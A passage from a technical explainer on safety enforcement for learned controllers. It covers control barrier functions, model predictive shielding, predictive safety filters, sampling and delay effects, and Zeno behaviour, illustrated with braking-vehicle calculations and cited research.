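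The number of tests such a check needs doesn't depend on the number of variables. For a set fixed in advance, about 2,300 random states without a failure would support the same statement, whether the system has two variables or 80. But the 1 percent refers to states chosen at random, while the states a learner visits depend on its actions. If the faulty states lie where the reward is highest, such as near the edge of the gate, the learner may enter them on almost every flight.

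The method can also handle inputs that no grid could cover. For a simulated race car, the network's input was an overhead image of the track with more than 16,000 pixels. A controller protected by the resulting safety filter had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds on tracks used in training, while the same controller without the filter crashed in 56 percent of trials. Having no collisions in 50 trials implies, with 95 percent confidence, that the collision rate under these conditions is below about 6 percent.

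Other researchers try to make the remaining errors less dangerous. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network to approximate a target function that is never higher than the true V, so the target's unsafe set contains every truly unsafe state. The enforcer then intervenes more often than necessary. The trained network may still differ from this target in places, so dangerous errors are less likely but still possible.

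Smith and colleagues try to restore some of the freedom that a cautious safe set takes away. They first certify a deliberately small safe set for the whole system, again with a statistical guarantee. During operation, they examine the area around the current state more closely and add back regions that the first check excluded. In drone-racing simulations, this increased the share of flights that reached the goal safely.

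## How does an enforcer correct an action chosen from a continuum?

So far the vehicle could only accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 4 m/s². A real car's pedals allow everything in between, so let the learner choose any acceleration a from −4 to 2 m/s², where negative values mean braking. The enforcer can no longer list the safe actions for each state, because there are infinitely many. Dividing the range into steps makes the list finite, but this only helps when a machine has few controls. A quadrotor has four motors, so with 20 speeds for each, the enforcer would have to check 160,000 combinations in every cell of the grid.

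The enforcer could still replace every rejected action with full braking, but when gentle braking is enough, that changes the learner's action more than necessary. To avoid this, the enforcer has to calculate, within one decision period, a safe action close to the one the learner proposed.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, limit how fast h may fall:

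dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh, with a constant κ. The closer the system is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may then approach that edge. It follows that

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−κt),

so h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

For the vehicle, h can be the margin d − v²/(2B). The gap changes at the rate −v and the stopping distance at the rate va/B, so dh/dt = −v(1 + a/B). With κ = 1 per second, the condition becomes −v(1 + a/B) ≥ −h, or

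a ≤ B(h/v − 1).

At 10 m/s and 15 metres from the obstacle, the margin is 2.5 metres and the limit is 4 × (0.25 − 1) = −3 m/s², so the vehicle must brake at 3 m/s² or more. At 30 metres, the margin is 17.5 metres and the limit is +3 m/s², so the vehicle may accelerate at its full 2 m/s². When the margin is zero, the limit is −4 m/s², so the vehicle must brake as hard as it can.

Ames and colleagues consider it too restrictive to require dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, as earlier researchers did. The vehicle would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the obstacle, since any weaker braking reduces the margin. If an enforcer applied the requirement only where h is zero, the action would jump from 2 to −4 m/s² at the edge of the safe set, and the controller might switch rapidly back and forth there, which engineers call chattering.

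The constant κ determines how early the enforcer intervenes. If the learner chooses full acceleration, the enforcer limits the acceleration once the margin falls below 1.5v/κ. At 10 m/s, this happens at a gap of 27.5 metres if κ is 1 and 14 metres if κ is 10.

Let the vehicle start 50 metres away at 10 m/s again, with a learner that always asks for full acceleration. The maximally permissive enforcer let it reach 14.1 m/s and then braked fully, so that it came to rest at the obstacle after 5.6 seconds. With κ = 1, the vehicle reaches only 12.6 m/s and then brakes more and more firmly, up to about 3.5 m/s². It comes within 15 centimetres of the obstacle after about 6 seconds and creeps ever more slowly over the rest. (This again supposes an enforcer that watches without pause.)

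### The nearest permitted action

When the learner controls only the acceleration, the correction is simple. If it asks for more than the limit, the enforcer sends the limit. When an action u has several components, the enforcer solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_L|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh and the limits of the actuators,

where u_L is the learner's action. In many machines, the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the action, so the condition on h is linear in u. An optimisation problem with a squared distance and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and computers can solve small ones very quickly. Ames and colleagues cite controllers of this form that ran 200 to 1,000 times per second on a human-sized walking robot and on model cars.

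Suppose a slow robot chooses its velocity directly, with one component towards a wall and one along it. If h is the distance to the wall and κ is 1, the robot's speed towards the wall in metres per second may not exceed its distance from the wall in metres. When the robot is half a metre away, the learner's proposed action is 1 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. The nearest permitted action is 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, so the robot approaches more slowly but keeps its speed along the wall.

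The same program can enforce safety on a controller designed by hand. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) applies it to a controller that smooths traffic but isn't necessarily safe. In a simulated cruise control, Ames and colleagues also put the driver's goal into the program. The car should drive at 22 m/s but must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The program penalizes missing the target speed but never allows the car to break the distance rule, so the car drives at its target speed while the road is clear and slows to the speed of the car in front when it has to.

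The nearest permitted action isn't always useful. If the robot's destination lies directly behind the wall, the learner chooses to drive straight at the wall. The nearest permitted action is to drive toward it more slowly, so the robot stops in front of the wall and stays there, although it could have driven around. The condition on h concerns only the present moment, so it doesn't reward a detour. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists such deadlocks among the open problems of enforcers based on barrier functions.

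### Why a valid h is hard to find

The guarantee holds only if every state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies the condition. The most obvious choice for the vehicle, h = d, doesn't work because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the acceleration. The condition then requires that v not exceed κd, and if the vehicle is already going faster than that, no action can correct it at once. Ames and colleagues give a general way to construct a barrier function in such cases, but it assumes actuators of unlimited strength. They wrote in 2016 that the design for limited actuators remained an open question.

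A seemingly sensible choice of h can also fail when braking is limited. Suppose h = d − 1.8v, so that the vehicle must stay at least 1.8 seconds away from the obstacle. The acceleration now appears in dh/dt, which is −v − 1.8a. At 20 m/s and 36 metres, h is zero, and the condition requires braking at 11.1 m/s² or more. The brakes deliver only 4 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. The vehicle needs 50 metres to stop from this speed, so it will crash even though it has kept the required 1.8-second gap up to this point.

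Ames and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Their first cruise control kept its distance but accelerated and braked harder than passengers find comfortable. They derived a new h from the motion of both cars under limited acceleration and braking. With this function, the car starts braking earlier and stays within all the limits.

The margin d − v²/(2B) works for the same reason, because it includes the strength of the brakes. Ames and colleagues use a similar formula to keep a car in its lane. In their formula, h is the sideways distance to the edge of the permitted strip minus the distance the car needs to stop drifting towards that edge.

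For machines without such a formula, the value function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can serve as h. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* describes a variant in which V may fall at a limited rate, like a barrier function. But computing V on a grid is impractical for more than a few variables. According to *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024), designers otherwise rely on expert knowledge or on techniques such as sum-of-squares optimisation, which searches for polynomials that can't be negative because they are sums of squares. It handles more variables than a grid but may find a smaller safe set.

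Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many learning methods assume somebody has already supplied a valid barrier function. Mistakes in designing these safety constraints can lead to violations. In ground-robot simulations in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026), one comparison controller broke the safety limit eight times because its quadratic program had no solution.

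### Keeping a rescue available

An enforcer can also work without h if it has a backup controller. It permits an action only if the backup controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards.

This idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, a complex, unverified controller runs the machine, and a simple, verified one serves as a backup. A decision module switches to the backup before the machine leaves the region where the backup can keep it safe. Engineers traditionally work out this region in advance, which again becomes difficult when there are many variables.

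Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, replaces the precomputed region with a simulation during operation. At every step, the shield does the following:

1. Predict the state that the learner's action would lead to.
2. From that state, simulate the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. Permit the learner's action if the simulated machine safely reaches a state where the backup controller can keep it safe forever. Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's action.

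If the backup controller can rescue the machine now, it can still do so after the next step. The shield allows the learner's action only after verifying that a rescue would still be possible afterward. Otherwise, the backup controller takes the first step of a rescue that the shield has already verified.

The vehicle's backup controller applies full braking, at 4 m/s², and a rescue succeeds if the vehicle stops before the obstacle. Suppose the shield decides every half second, and the learner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, half a second of acceleration leaves a gap of 24.75 metres and a speed of 11 m/s. The vehicle then needs 15.1 metres to stop, so the shield permits the action. If the obstacle is 15 metres away, the same action would leave only 9.75 metres, so the shield brakes instead. The learner regains control as soon as it proposes an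 action that passes the check, so the vehicle need not stop completely.

The shield checks only the state ahead of the machine, so it avoids the exponential computation that a grid requires. Its computing time grows in proportion to N. If a simulation takes too long, the shield can reject the learner's action without endangering the machine.

Many machines can't be kept safe just by braking. For a cart that balances a pole, Bastani combined two controllers. A learned recovery policy brings the cart and pole almost to a standstill, and a conventional controller then keeps the pole upright. The recovery policy needs no proof of its own, because the shield simulates it before using it.

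In simulation, the cart had to move right while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians of vertical. The main policy, trained on 200-step runs, was safe in tests of that length but was almost never in a safe state in 1,000-step runs. The shielded policy stayed safe in both tests, but in the shorter runs the cart covered less distance than it did without a shield. When Bastani removed the recovery policy, the cart could hardly move, because it had to stay where the conventional controller alone could balance the pole.

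This experiment doesn't prove that the cart will stay safe. Bastani's guarantee for machines that need balancing requires polynomial dynamics, and he had to approximate the cart's equations because they aren't polynomial. The method also assumes that the dynamics are known and free of random disturbances. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to random dynamics.

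A predictive safety filter searches for a new rescue plan at every step instead of relying on a fixed backup controller. Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed it in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). Like model predictive control, it calculates a whole sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1), but with a different aim:

minimise |u₀ − u_L|², subject to safe predicted states and a final state in a set where the machine can stay safe forever.

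The filter applies u₀. If the model is exact, the rest of the plan is still valid at the next step, so the filter has at least one plan to fall back on.

When the gap is 15 metres and the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s, the filter brakes at only 1.9 m/s² for the first half second. The gap is then 10.24 metres and the speed 9.05 m/s, and full braking is just enough to stop the vehicle in time.

### Comparing the corrections

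The methods intervene to different degrees in the same situation. In the table, the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s, 15 metres from the obstacle, and the learner's proposed acceleration is 2 m/s².

| Enforcer | Acceleration it sends | Computation at each decision | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function, κ = 1 | −3 m/s² | A small quadratic program | A valid h |
| Model predictive shielding | −4 m/s² | A simulation of up to N steps | A backup controller and a set where it stays safe |
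| Predictive safety filter | −1.9 m/s² | An optimisation over N actions | A set of safe final states |

All three also need a model of the machine. Most safety filters need one both when they are designed and while they run, according to *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a learned function that rates a state and an action together, so the filter no longer has to predict the next state.

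Model predictive shielding is conservative if the backup controller brakes more gently than the brakes allow, or if the simulation is too short. For example, a two-second simulation is too short to show that a vehicle travelling faster than 8 m/s would stop, so the shield would hold the vehicle to 8 m/s even on an empty road.

A predictive safety filter can find safe manoeuvres that a fixed backup controller would miss, such as steering around an obstacle when there is no room left to stop. But optimising N actions at once is hard when the dynamics are nonlinear, which Bastani gives as the reason early methods of this kind concentrated on linear systems. Simulating a backup controller can also be slow. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield does this with a learned model, and they report that the checks take up most of the training time if the shield runs at every step.

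The gentlest correction also leaves the least room for error. After braking at 1.9 m/s², the vehicle has no margin left. If the brakes then deliver slightly less than 4 m/s², the filter's optimisation problem has no solution because no valid plan remains. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can make a predictive safety filter fail in this way. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it allows the limits to be exceeded, with a penalty. Its solution guides the machine back to states where the original filter works. Such a recovery is possible when a temperature has risen slightly too high, but not after a collision.

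### Guaranteeing that a permitted action exists

Even with a perfect model, an enforcer can have no permitted action to choose if its rules conflict, as they do for a vehicle with a wall ahead and a truck behind. A set of rules is realizable if every possible situation has at least one action that obeys all of them.

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) checks this before the shield is used. The paper's simulated robot has to reach a target without a map. At every step it chooses how far to turn and how far to drive, and 23 laser beams measure the distance to nearby obstacles. The robot may not turn towards a side where an obstacle is too close, and it may not drive further than the free space in front of or behind it.

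With these rules alone, the robot often moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until its time ran out. The researchers therefore added a rule that forbids the robot to repeat a recent action in the same place. Exact repetitions are rare in a continuum, so the shield divides places and actions into cells and compares the cells. However, this rule might forbid the only actions that the collision rules still allow.

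To rule this out, a program checks every possible combination of sensor readings and remembered actions. This check is undecidable in general because the rules are formulas about real numbers that change over time. Kim and colleagues make it decidable by allowing only rules for which the current state and action fully determine the relevant future values. The designer therefore has to know exactly how the state and action determine those values.

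Testing can miss the problem. Kim and colleagues tried nine combinations of memory length and number of action cells, each in 500 episodes. With a memory of 13 steps and three cells, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 288 episodes. With a memory of 100 steps and 30 cells, this never happened, but the check proved that it could. (A hundred remembered actions are enough to block all 30 cells.)

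The main tests used rules that had passed the check. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot reached its target, followed by the share that ended in a collision. In the last column, the shield searches for the permitted turn closest to the one the learner chose, and uses any permitted action if the search takes too long.

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | With memory rule | With nearest turn |
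|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
| The same, without its distance sensors | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

For the fully trained policy, the gains in success are about as large as the variation between the five sets of runs, so they are weak evidence. The policy without distance sensors needed far more corrections, and searching for the nearest turn raised its success rate from 47 to 69 percent. The remaining collisions happened because obstacles fit between the laser beams, and checking the rules cannot prevent such collisions.

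The robot is also an easy case because it has no momentum. It chooses how far to move at each step, so it can always avoid a collision by standing still. For the vehicle, a rule that the gap must not fall below zero in the next half second isn't realizable, because no action satisfies it when the vehicle is one metre from the obstacle and travelling at 10 m/s. The check covers this state even if a shielded vehicle could never enter it, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the check overly cautious. For the rules to pass, the designer has to restrict them to states with a margin of zero or more. The check can therefore reveal that a safe set is missing, but the designer still has to find one. Kim and colleagues also say that computing a corrected action remains too slow for real-time use.

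### Letting the learner choose among safe control laws

If a learner only switches between control laws known to be safe in any order of use, as in Perkins and Barto's 2002 work, its actions never need correcting, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

Switching between laws can be unsafe even if each law is safe on its own. One law might steer a car to the left of a post and another to the right, and a learner that keeps switching between them could hit the post. Perkins and Barto prevented such conflicts by requiring every law on the list to reduce the same Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy, so that any sequence of the laws reduces it too.

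A shared barrier function can play this role for the vehicle. Suppose the learner can switch between three laws with κ = 0.5, 1 and 3, each of which accelerates as much as its limit allows. All three satisfy dh/dt ≥ −3h, so the margin never becomes negative, however often the learner switches. The learner can discover when caution is worthwhile. But far from the obstacle, all three laws accelerate at 2 m/s², so a learner rewarded for saving electricity could never discover that coasting is better.

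## What can go wrong between two decisions?

A vehicle's digital controller reads the sensors, chooses an acceleration and holds it until its next decision, T seconds later. The vehicle keeps moving in the meantime, so an enforcer has to guarantee safety for the whole interval even though it can act only at the start. A shorter decision period reduces the danger but leaves less time to compute.

### Obstacles between two checks

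At 20 m/s, with a decision every half second, the vehicle travels 10 metres between decisions. Suppose an enforcer predicts where the vehicle will be at each of the next few decisions and checks that none of these positions is inside an obstacle. If a parked car is 4.5 metres long, one predicted position may be 3 metres before it and the next 2.5 metres past it. Both positions are free, so the enforcer approves the plan even though the vehicle would hit the car.

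Barrier functions designed for discrete time steps have the same weakness. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) points out that they enforce safety only at the sample times, so the system may briefly violate a limit between samples. The paper's crane controller therefore requires a higher predicted barrier value at the next sample, to leave a margin for what might happen before then.

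A simple safety margin for the parked car is to treat it as 5 metres longer at each end. The predicted positions are 10 metres apart, so every point on the path is within 5 metres of one of them, and at least one prediction will fall inside the lengthened car.

### Approving a fatal action

The vehicle can crash even if the enforcer checks its current state correctly. Suppose it is moving at 10 m/s, 13 metres from the obstacle. It could stop in 12.5 metres, so the state is safe. If the enforcer therefore lets it accelerate for the next half second, it covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 m/s. It then needs 15.1 metres to stop but has only 7.75. Even with full braking from that moment, it hits the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s.

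The enforcer has to check the state at the next decision instead, as the condition computed by the algorithm of Kabra and colleagues does. Rearranged, and allowing the vehicle to stop exactly at the obstacle, that condition is

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

The first term is the stopping distance from the present speed. The second is the extra distance needed because intervention is impossible for T seconds. It equals the distance covered in that time multiplied by A/B + 1, because the vehicle must also brake to lose the speed it gains. At 10 m/s, the vehicle may accelerate only if the gap is at least 20.4 metres for T = 0.5 seconds, or 14.0 metres for T = 0.1 seconds.

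Checking only the end of the interval is enough here because the vehicle never moves away from the obstacle. If the gap is still positive at the end, it was positive throughout. This may not be true for a robot that turns a corner, so its enforcer has to check the whole path.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves the safety of robots that move in two dimensions and react with a delay. Its proofs use symbols for quantities such as reaction time and braking strength, so they hold for all values of these quantities. They also cover moving obstacles, and the robot needs to know only the obstacles' maximum speed. A robot can't stop an obstacle from running into it, so for moving obstacles the paper proves "passive safety", which means that the robot is standing still if a collision happens.

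Suppose the obstacle may approach the vehicle at up to 1 m/s. If the vehicle accelerates from 10 m/s for half a second and then brakes, it stops after 3.25 seconds in total. The obstacle may have moved 3.25 metres by then, so the required gap rises from 20.4 to 23.6 metres.

### Barrier conditions for held actions

The barrier condition limits how fast the margin h may shrink, and it guarantees safety only if it holds at every moment. If an enforcer checks the condition once and then keeps the action fixed, the condition may fail before the next check. For example, with κ = 10, the condition permits full acceleration at 10 m/s when the gap is 14 metres. After half a second of that acceleration, the gap is 8.75 metres and the vehicle needs 15.1 metres to stop.

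A more cautious κ doesn't fully solve the problem. With κ = 1, the enforcer intervenes early at 10 m/s, but it can fail when the vehicle is barely moving. At 0.1 m/s and a gap of 16 centimetres, the condition permits full acceleration because the margin is shrinking very slowly. In half a second, the vehicle would travel 30 centimetres, which is more than the gap.

*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) makes the safety condition stricter at each check, so that the system stays safe until the next one. The added margin has to cover the most that the condition's value can change between checks. One way to bound this change is to multiply the highest speed at which the state can move by the length of the interval and the greatest steepness of the terms in the condition. This is safe but can be very conservative, because the highest speed and the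 greatest steepness may never occur together.

Their least conservative bound of this kind uses the second derivative of h. Let η be the fastest rate at which dh/dt can fall during the interval. Then

h(t + T) ≥ h(t) + T·dh/dt − ηT²/2,

where dh/dt is the rate at the moment of the check. To keep the right-hand side at zero or more, the enforcer requires

dh/dt ≥ −h/T + ηT/2.

For the vehicle, dh/dt = −v(1 + a/B), so the margin h falls fastest at the maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². At 10 m/s with T = 0.5 seconds, the condition permits full acceleration if the margin is at least 7.875 metres. Adding the stopping distance of 12.5 metres gives the 20.4-metre gap calculated above.

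The extra term in this condition, ηT/2, is 0.75 m/s. With κ = 1, the bound based on three factors adds about 29 m/s, which is faster than the margin can shrink at this speed. The 29 m/s figure depends on the choice of units, because the calculation combines metres with metres per second. Breeden and colleagues prove that the second-derivative term is never more than half as large as the three-factor term.

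How conservative the enforcer is also depends on which states its worst-case bound covers. A global bound covers the whole safe set, so a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s may have to allow for changes that occur only at 40 m/s. A local bound covers only the states the vehicle can reach before the next decision. It is less conservative, but the enforcer has to calculate it during operation. In simulations of a robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation, both achieved their goals with the new conditions in cases where an older one failed.

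Even the second-derivative condition rejects every action in a thin strip at the edge of the safe set, although full braking there is safe. Full braking keeps the vehicle's margin constant, so dh/dt is zero and the condition requires a margin of at least ηT²/2, which is 37.5 centimetres for T = 0.5 seconds and 1.5 centimetres for T = 0.1 seconds. The vehicle can enter this strip, since accelerating from a margin of 7.875 metres reduces it to zero. The enforcer therefore needs an extra rule that always permits full braking.

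Some engineers leave the condition unchanged and accept a small violation. *Power System CBFs* (2026) shows that the system then stays within an enlarged safe set, and that the enlargement is at most proportional to the time between samples. A small violation may be acceptable for a voltage that can briefly exceed its limit, but not for a car in front of a wall.

### What newer versions improve

Sometimes the action affects the barrier function h only indirectly, as the vehicle's acceleration does when h is the gap d. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) extends the second-derivative method to such cases. For the vehicle, it would apply the method to κd − v, whose rate of change includes the acceleration. As long as κd − v stays at zero or above between samples, the gap does too.

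The method also makes it less likely that the enforcer will have no permitted action. The basic version requires h, or the quantity that replaces it, to be at least as large at the next sample as the continuous barrier condition would guarantee. With the parameter values used in the simulations, that minimum is about 82 percent of the present value. The relaxed version can lower the requirement, to zero if necessary, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The robot can then approach the edge of the safe set faster than planned, but it is still not allowed to cross it.

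In one simulation, a robot had to pass a round obstacle and reach a target within five seconds, making a decision every tenth of a second. With the ordinary barrier condition, it crossed the edge of the obstacle from two starting directions. The basic sampling-aware version prevented this, but its optimisation problem had no solution in those two cases and two others. The relaxed version reached the target safely from every direction tested, and also completed a 22-second course with three obstacles.

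These simulations don't show that a solution always exists, and the relaxed problem can still have none if the brakes are too weak. The researchers also suggest estimating the bound on the second derivative from three to five points per interval to save time, but the guarantee then requires an extra allowance for what happens between those points. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) derives a related condition for several machines at once, again by bounding the worst error within an interval.

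### Acting between clock ticks

An enforcer can keep a smaller safety margin if it can act between decisions, as the cruise-control enforcer of Sarwar and colleagues does. The controller issues one command per second, and each time, the enforcer runs a hybrid automaton forward through the coming second. The automaton's modes have limits on the distance to the car in front. If this calculation shows that the car will reach a limit before the next command, the enforcer can change the current command exactly when the car reaches it.

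In their example, the car may accelerate only when it is at least 100 metres behind the car ahead. At 1 second, the controller issues a command to accelerate, but the gap is 98.9 metres. The car ahead is moving faster, so the gap widens to 100 metres at 1.29 seconds, when the enforcer carries out the command. By 5.22 seconds, the accelerating car has closed the gap to 100 metres again, and the enforcer inserts a command to cruise. At 10.67 seconds, the gap falls to 70 metres, and the enforcer inserts a command to decelerate.

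An enforcer that could act only at the ticks would have to stop the acceleration at 5 seconds, slightly earlier than necessary. If it waited until 6 seconds, the car would already have broken the 100-metre rule and would be moving 2.3 m/s faster than with the inserted command.

On a laptop processor, the enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event. That is less than half a percent of the one-second tick, but it would be too slow for a robot that makes 1,000 decisions per second. The average comes from a single 15-second example and doesn't show how long the slowest response took. The researchers have not yet tested the enforcer on physical hardware.

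The method works only if a program can calculate when the automaton will reach a limit. The researchers therefore restrict it to timed automata, initialized rectangular automata and time-bounded monotonic linear hybrid automata. In the last class, no variable may both rise and fall, and the analysis covers only a limited period. The cruise control doesn't seem to belong to any of the three, because the gap changes at a rate that depends on the speed. But a simple formula describes its motion, so a program can still calculate when it will reach a limit.

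### Late measurements and late actions

Sensors and actuators also add delays. Suppose every command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the vehicle's motor and brakes, and the vehicle is already accelerating. If the enforcer permits further acceleration now, the next command can't take effect for 0.7 seconds. The enforcer therefore has to use T = 0.7 in the formula, which raises the required gap at 10 m/s from 20.4 to 23.7 metres.

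A late measurement does less harm if nothing unpredictable has happened since. The enforcer has a record of the commands it has sent, so it can calculate the car's present position from an old reading, but it can't do this for a pedestrian. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a pedestrian moves up to 1 metre in any direction in half a second. If the reading is 1.5 seconds old, the pedestrian may be 3 metres from the observed position, and the enforcer has to keep the car safe for every position within that distance.

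Their algorithm computes a shield for a given maximum delay, measured in half-second steps. The shield has to store every action the car has taken since the last state it received, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the delay. To limit the work, the algorithm first solves the problem without delay, then for a delay of one step, and so on. If the car can't be kept safe from a particular state when the delay is short, it can't be when the delay is longer either, so the algorithm can discard that state before continuing.

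For two simulated cars approaching a junction, the computation still took 13 seconds for a delay of one step, 48 seconds for two and 167 seconds for three. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier. It also often switched on and off during a single approach, because it kept reacting to the possibility of dangerous moves that the other car didn't make.

In a simpler simulation, a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. Over 2,000 steps, the robot collected an average of 42.5 treasures without delay and 26.8 with a delay of three steps. The number of interventions rose from 91 to 122.

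No collisions happened in the driving tests. In the pedestrian scenario, however, the shield occasionally reached states where it had no permitted action, which the researchers attribute to errors from dividing continuous motion into steps. The proof doesn't cover those states, so the absence of collisions there is only a test result.

### Missed deadlines

Calculating a safe action takes time, during which the system's state changes. If the calculation takes a tenth of a second, a vehicle travelling towards an obstacle at 10 m/s gets a metre closer in that time. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* that analyses of barrier-function filters typically ignore this delay.

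Before calculating a new action, one filter for linear systems sets the time at which that action will take effect. The previous action continues until then, and the filter stores the new one if it is ready early. The computing time thus becomes a known delay that the filter can allow for in advance.

This requires a calculation that reliably finishes in time, which engineers can achieve for small problems even at high speed. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) tested a filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new decision every 150 microseconds. The slowest calculation took 28.04 microseconds. They also describe a faster approximation based on machine learning, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact calculation.

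Other programs on the same computer can slow the filter. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes reserving memory bandwidth for the safety software or running it on a separate controller. It also recommends a fallback action in case the optimisation fails.

A fallback is essential when nobody knows how long the analysis might take. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that analyses the next decision while the agent is on its way to it. For example, while a service robot drives along a corridor, the shield calculates how risky each turn at the far end would be. It considers only situations the robot can reach soon, so it can work in surroundings too large to analyse in advance.

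The researchers tested the method on the computer game Snake, where the agent has to choose a direction at every crossing. They timed 200 shield computations. All of them took less than a second when the shield looked up to 17 steps ahead. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. At close to 30 steps, the slowest took minutes.

The method has no upper limit on its computing time, so the agent may reach a crossing before the shield has finished. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the agent can do something harmless in the meantime, such as waiting. A service robot can stop at the end of a corridor. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s covers 30 metres in three seconds, so it can't keep going until the shield finishes.

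An enforcer can still use a slow analysis if it sets a time limit. At 10 m/s with a gap of 50 metres, a vehicle has a margin of 37.5 metres beyond its braking distance. At constant speed, the margin shrinks by 10 metres per second, so the enforcer can wait up to 3.75 seconds for a result before the vehicle has to brake fully. An enforcer that acts only every T seconds has to start braking at its last decision before that limit. A slow analysis then delays the vehicle but doesn't cause a crash. A cart that balances a pole can't wait in this way, because it needs a backup controller to keep the pole upright.

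### How far ahead to look

An analysis that covers only a limited number of steps can also miss a danger just beyond the last one. The agent can then enter a state in which every action is risky. The shield of Könighofer and colleagues always permits the least risky action, so the agent can continue, but even that action may be dangerous. They recommend looking ahead further than the distance between two neighbouring decision points, by an amount that depends on the application.

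The vehicle's enforcer has to look ahead until the vehicle has stopped. The table shows how the decision period affects the required gap and the number of steps when the vehicle accelerates from 10 m/s for one period and then brakes.

| Decision period | Gap needed to accelerate | Steps until the vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 29.0 m | 4 |
| 0.5 s | 20.4 m | 7 |
| 0.1 s | 14.0 m | 27 |
| 0.01 s | 12.7 m | 252 |

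Shortening the period from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds saves 6.4 metres, but the analysis needs almost four times as many steps and must finish in a fifth of the time. If the enforcer simulates a single backup controller, the computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps. If it explores every possible sequence of events, as in the Snake experiments, the time grows exponentially, and shorter periods soon make the analysis impossible.

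No algorithm can calculate, for every hybrid system, how far ahead is far enough to look. If one could, searching that far would decide reachability for the stopwatch automata described earlier, which is undecidable. A predictive safety filter avoids this problem by requiring its plans to end in a safe final state, such as standing still in front of the obstacle.

### Infinitely many switches

An enforcer that may act at any moment can run into a different problem. Suppose two water tanks each lose 1 litre per second, and a single hose adds 1.5 litres per second to one tank at a time. Neither tank may fall below a minimum level. The enforcer moves the hose to a tank as soon as that tank reaches its minimum.

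Suppose the first tank is at its minimum and receives the water, while the second has 1 litre to spare. After one second, the second tank reaches its minimum, and the first has gained half a litre. The enforcer moves the hose, and the first tank is back at its minimum after another half second. The next intervals last 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of a second, and so on. Together they add up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 seconds.

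In the model, the hose moves infinitely often within two seconds, which researchers call Zeno behaviour, and neither tank ever falls below its minimum. No real hose can move that fast. The tanks together lose half a litre per second more than they receive, so at least one must soon fall below its minimum. A proof that every switch leaves the tanks safe is correct, but it covers only the first two seconds.

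Zeno behaviour can come from the machine's model as well as from the enforcer. If a ball loses half its speed at every bounce, each flight lasts half as long as the one before, so in the model infinitely many bounces happen in a finite time. A program that simulates one bounce after another never gets past that time. The designer has to add a rule for what happens next, such as treating the ball as at rest once its speed is very low.

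A controller that makes at most one decision every T seconds can't switch infinitely often in a finite time. For the tanks, the method of deleting unsafe cells would then show that no strategy is safe for long. Sarwar and colleagues' enforcer can insert commands at any time between ticks. For a property to be enforceable, they require a safe command in every permitted state, but this doesn't rule out ever more frequent insertions.

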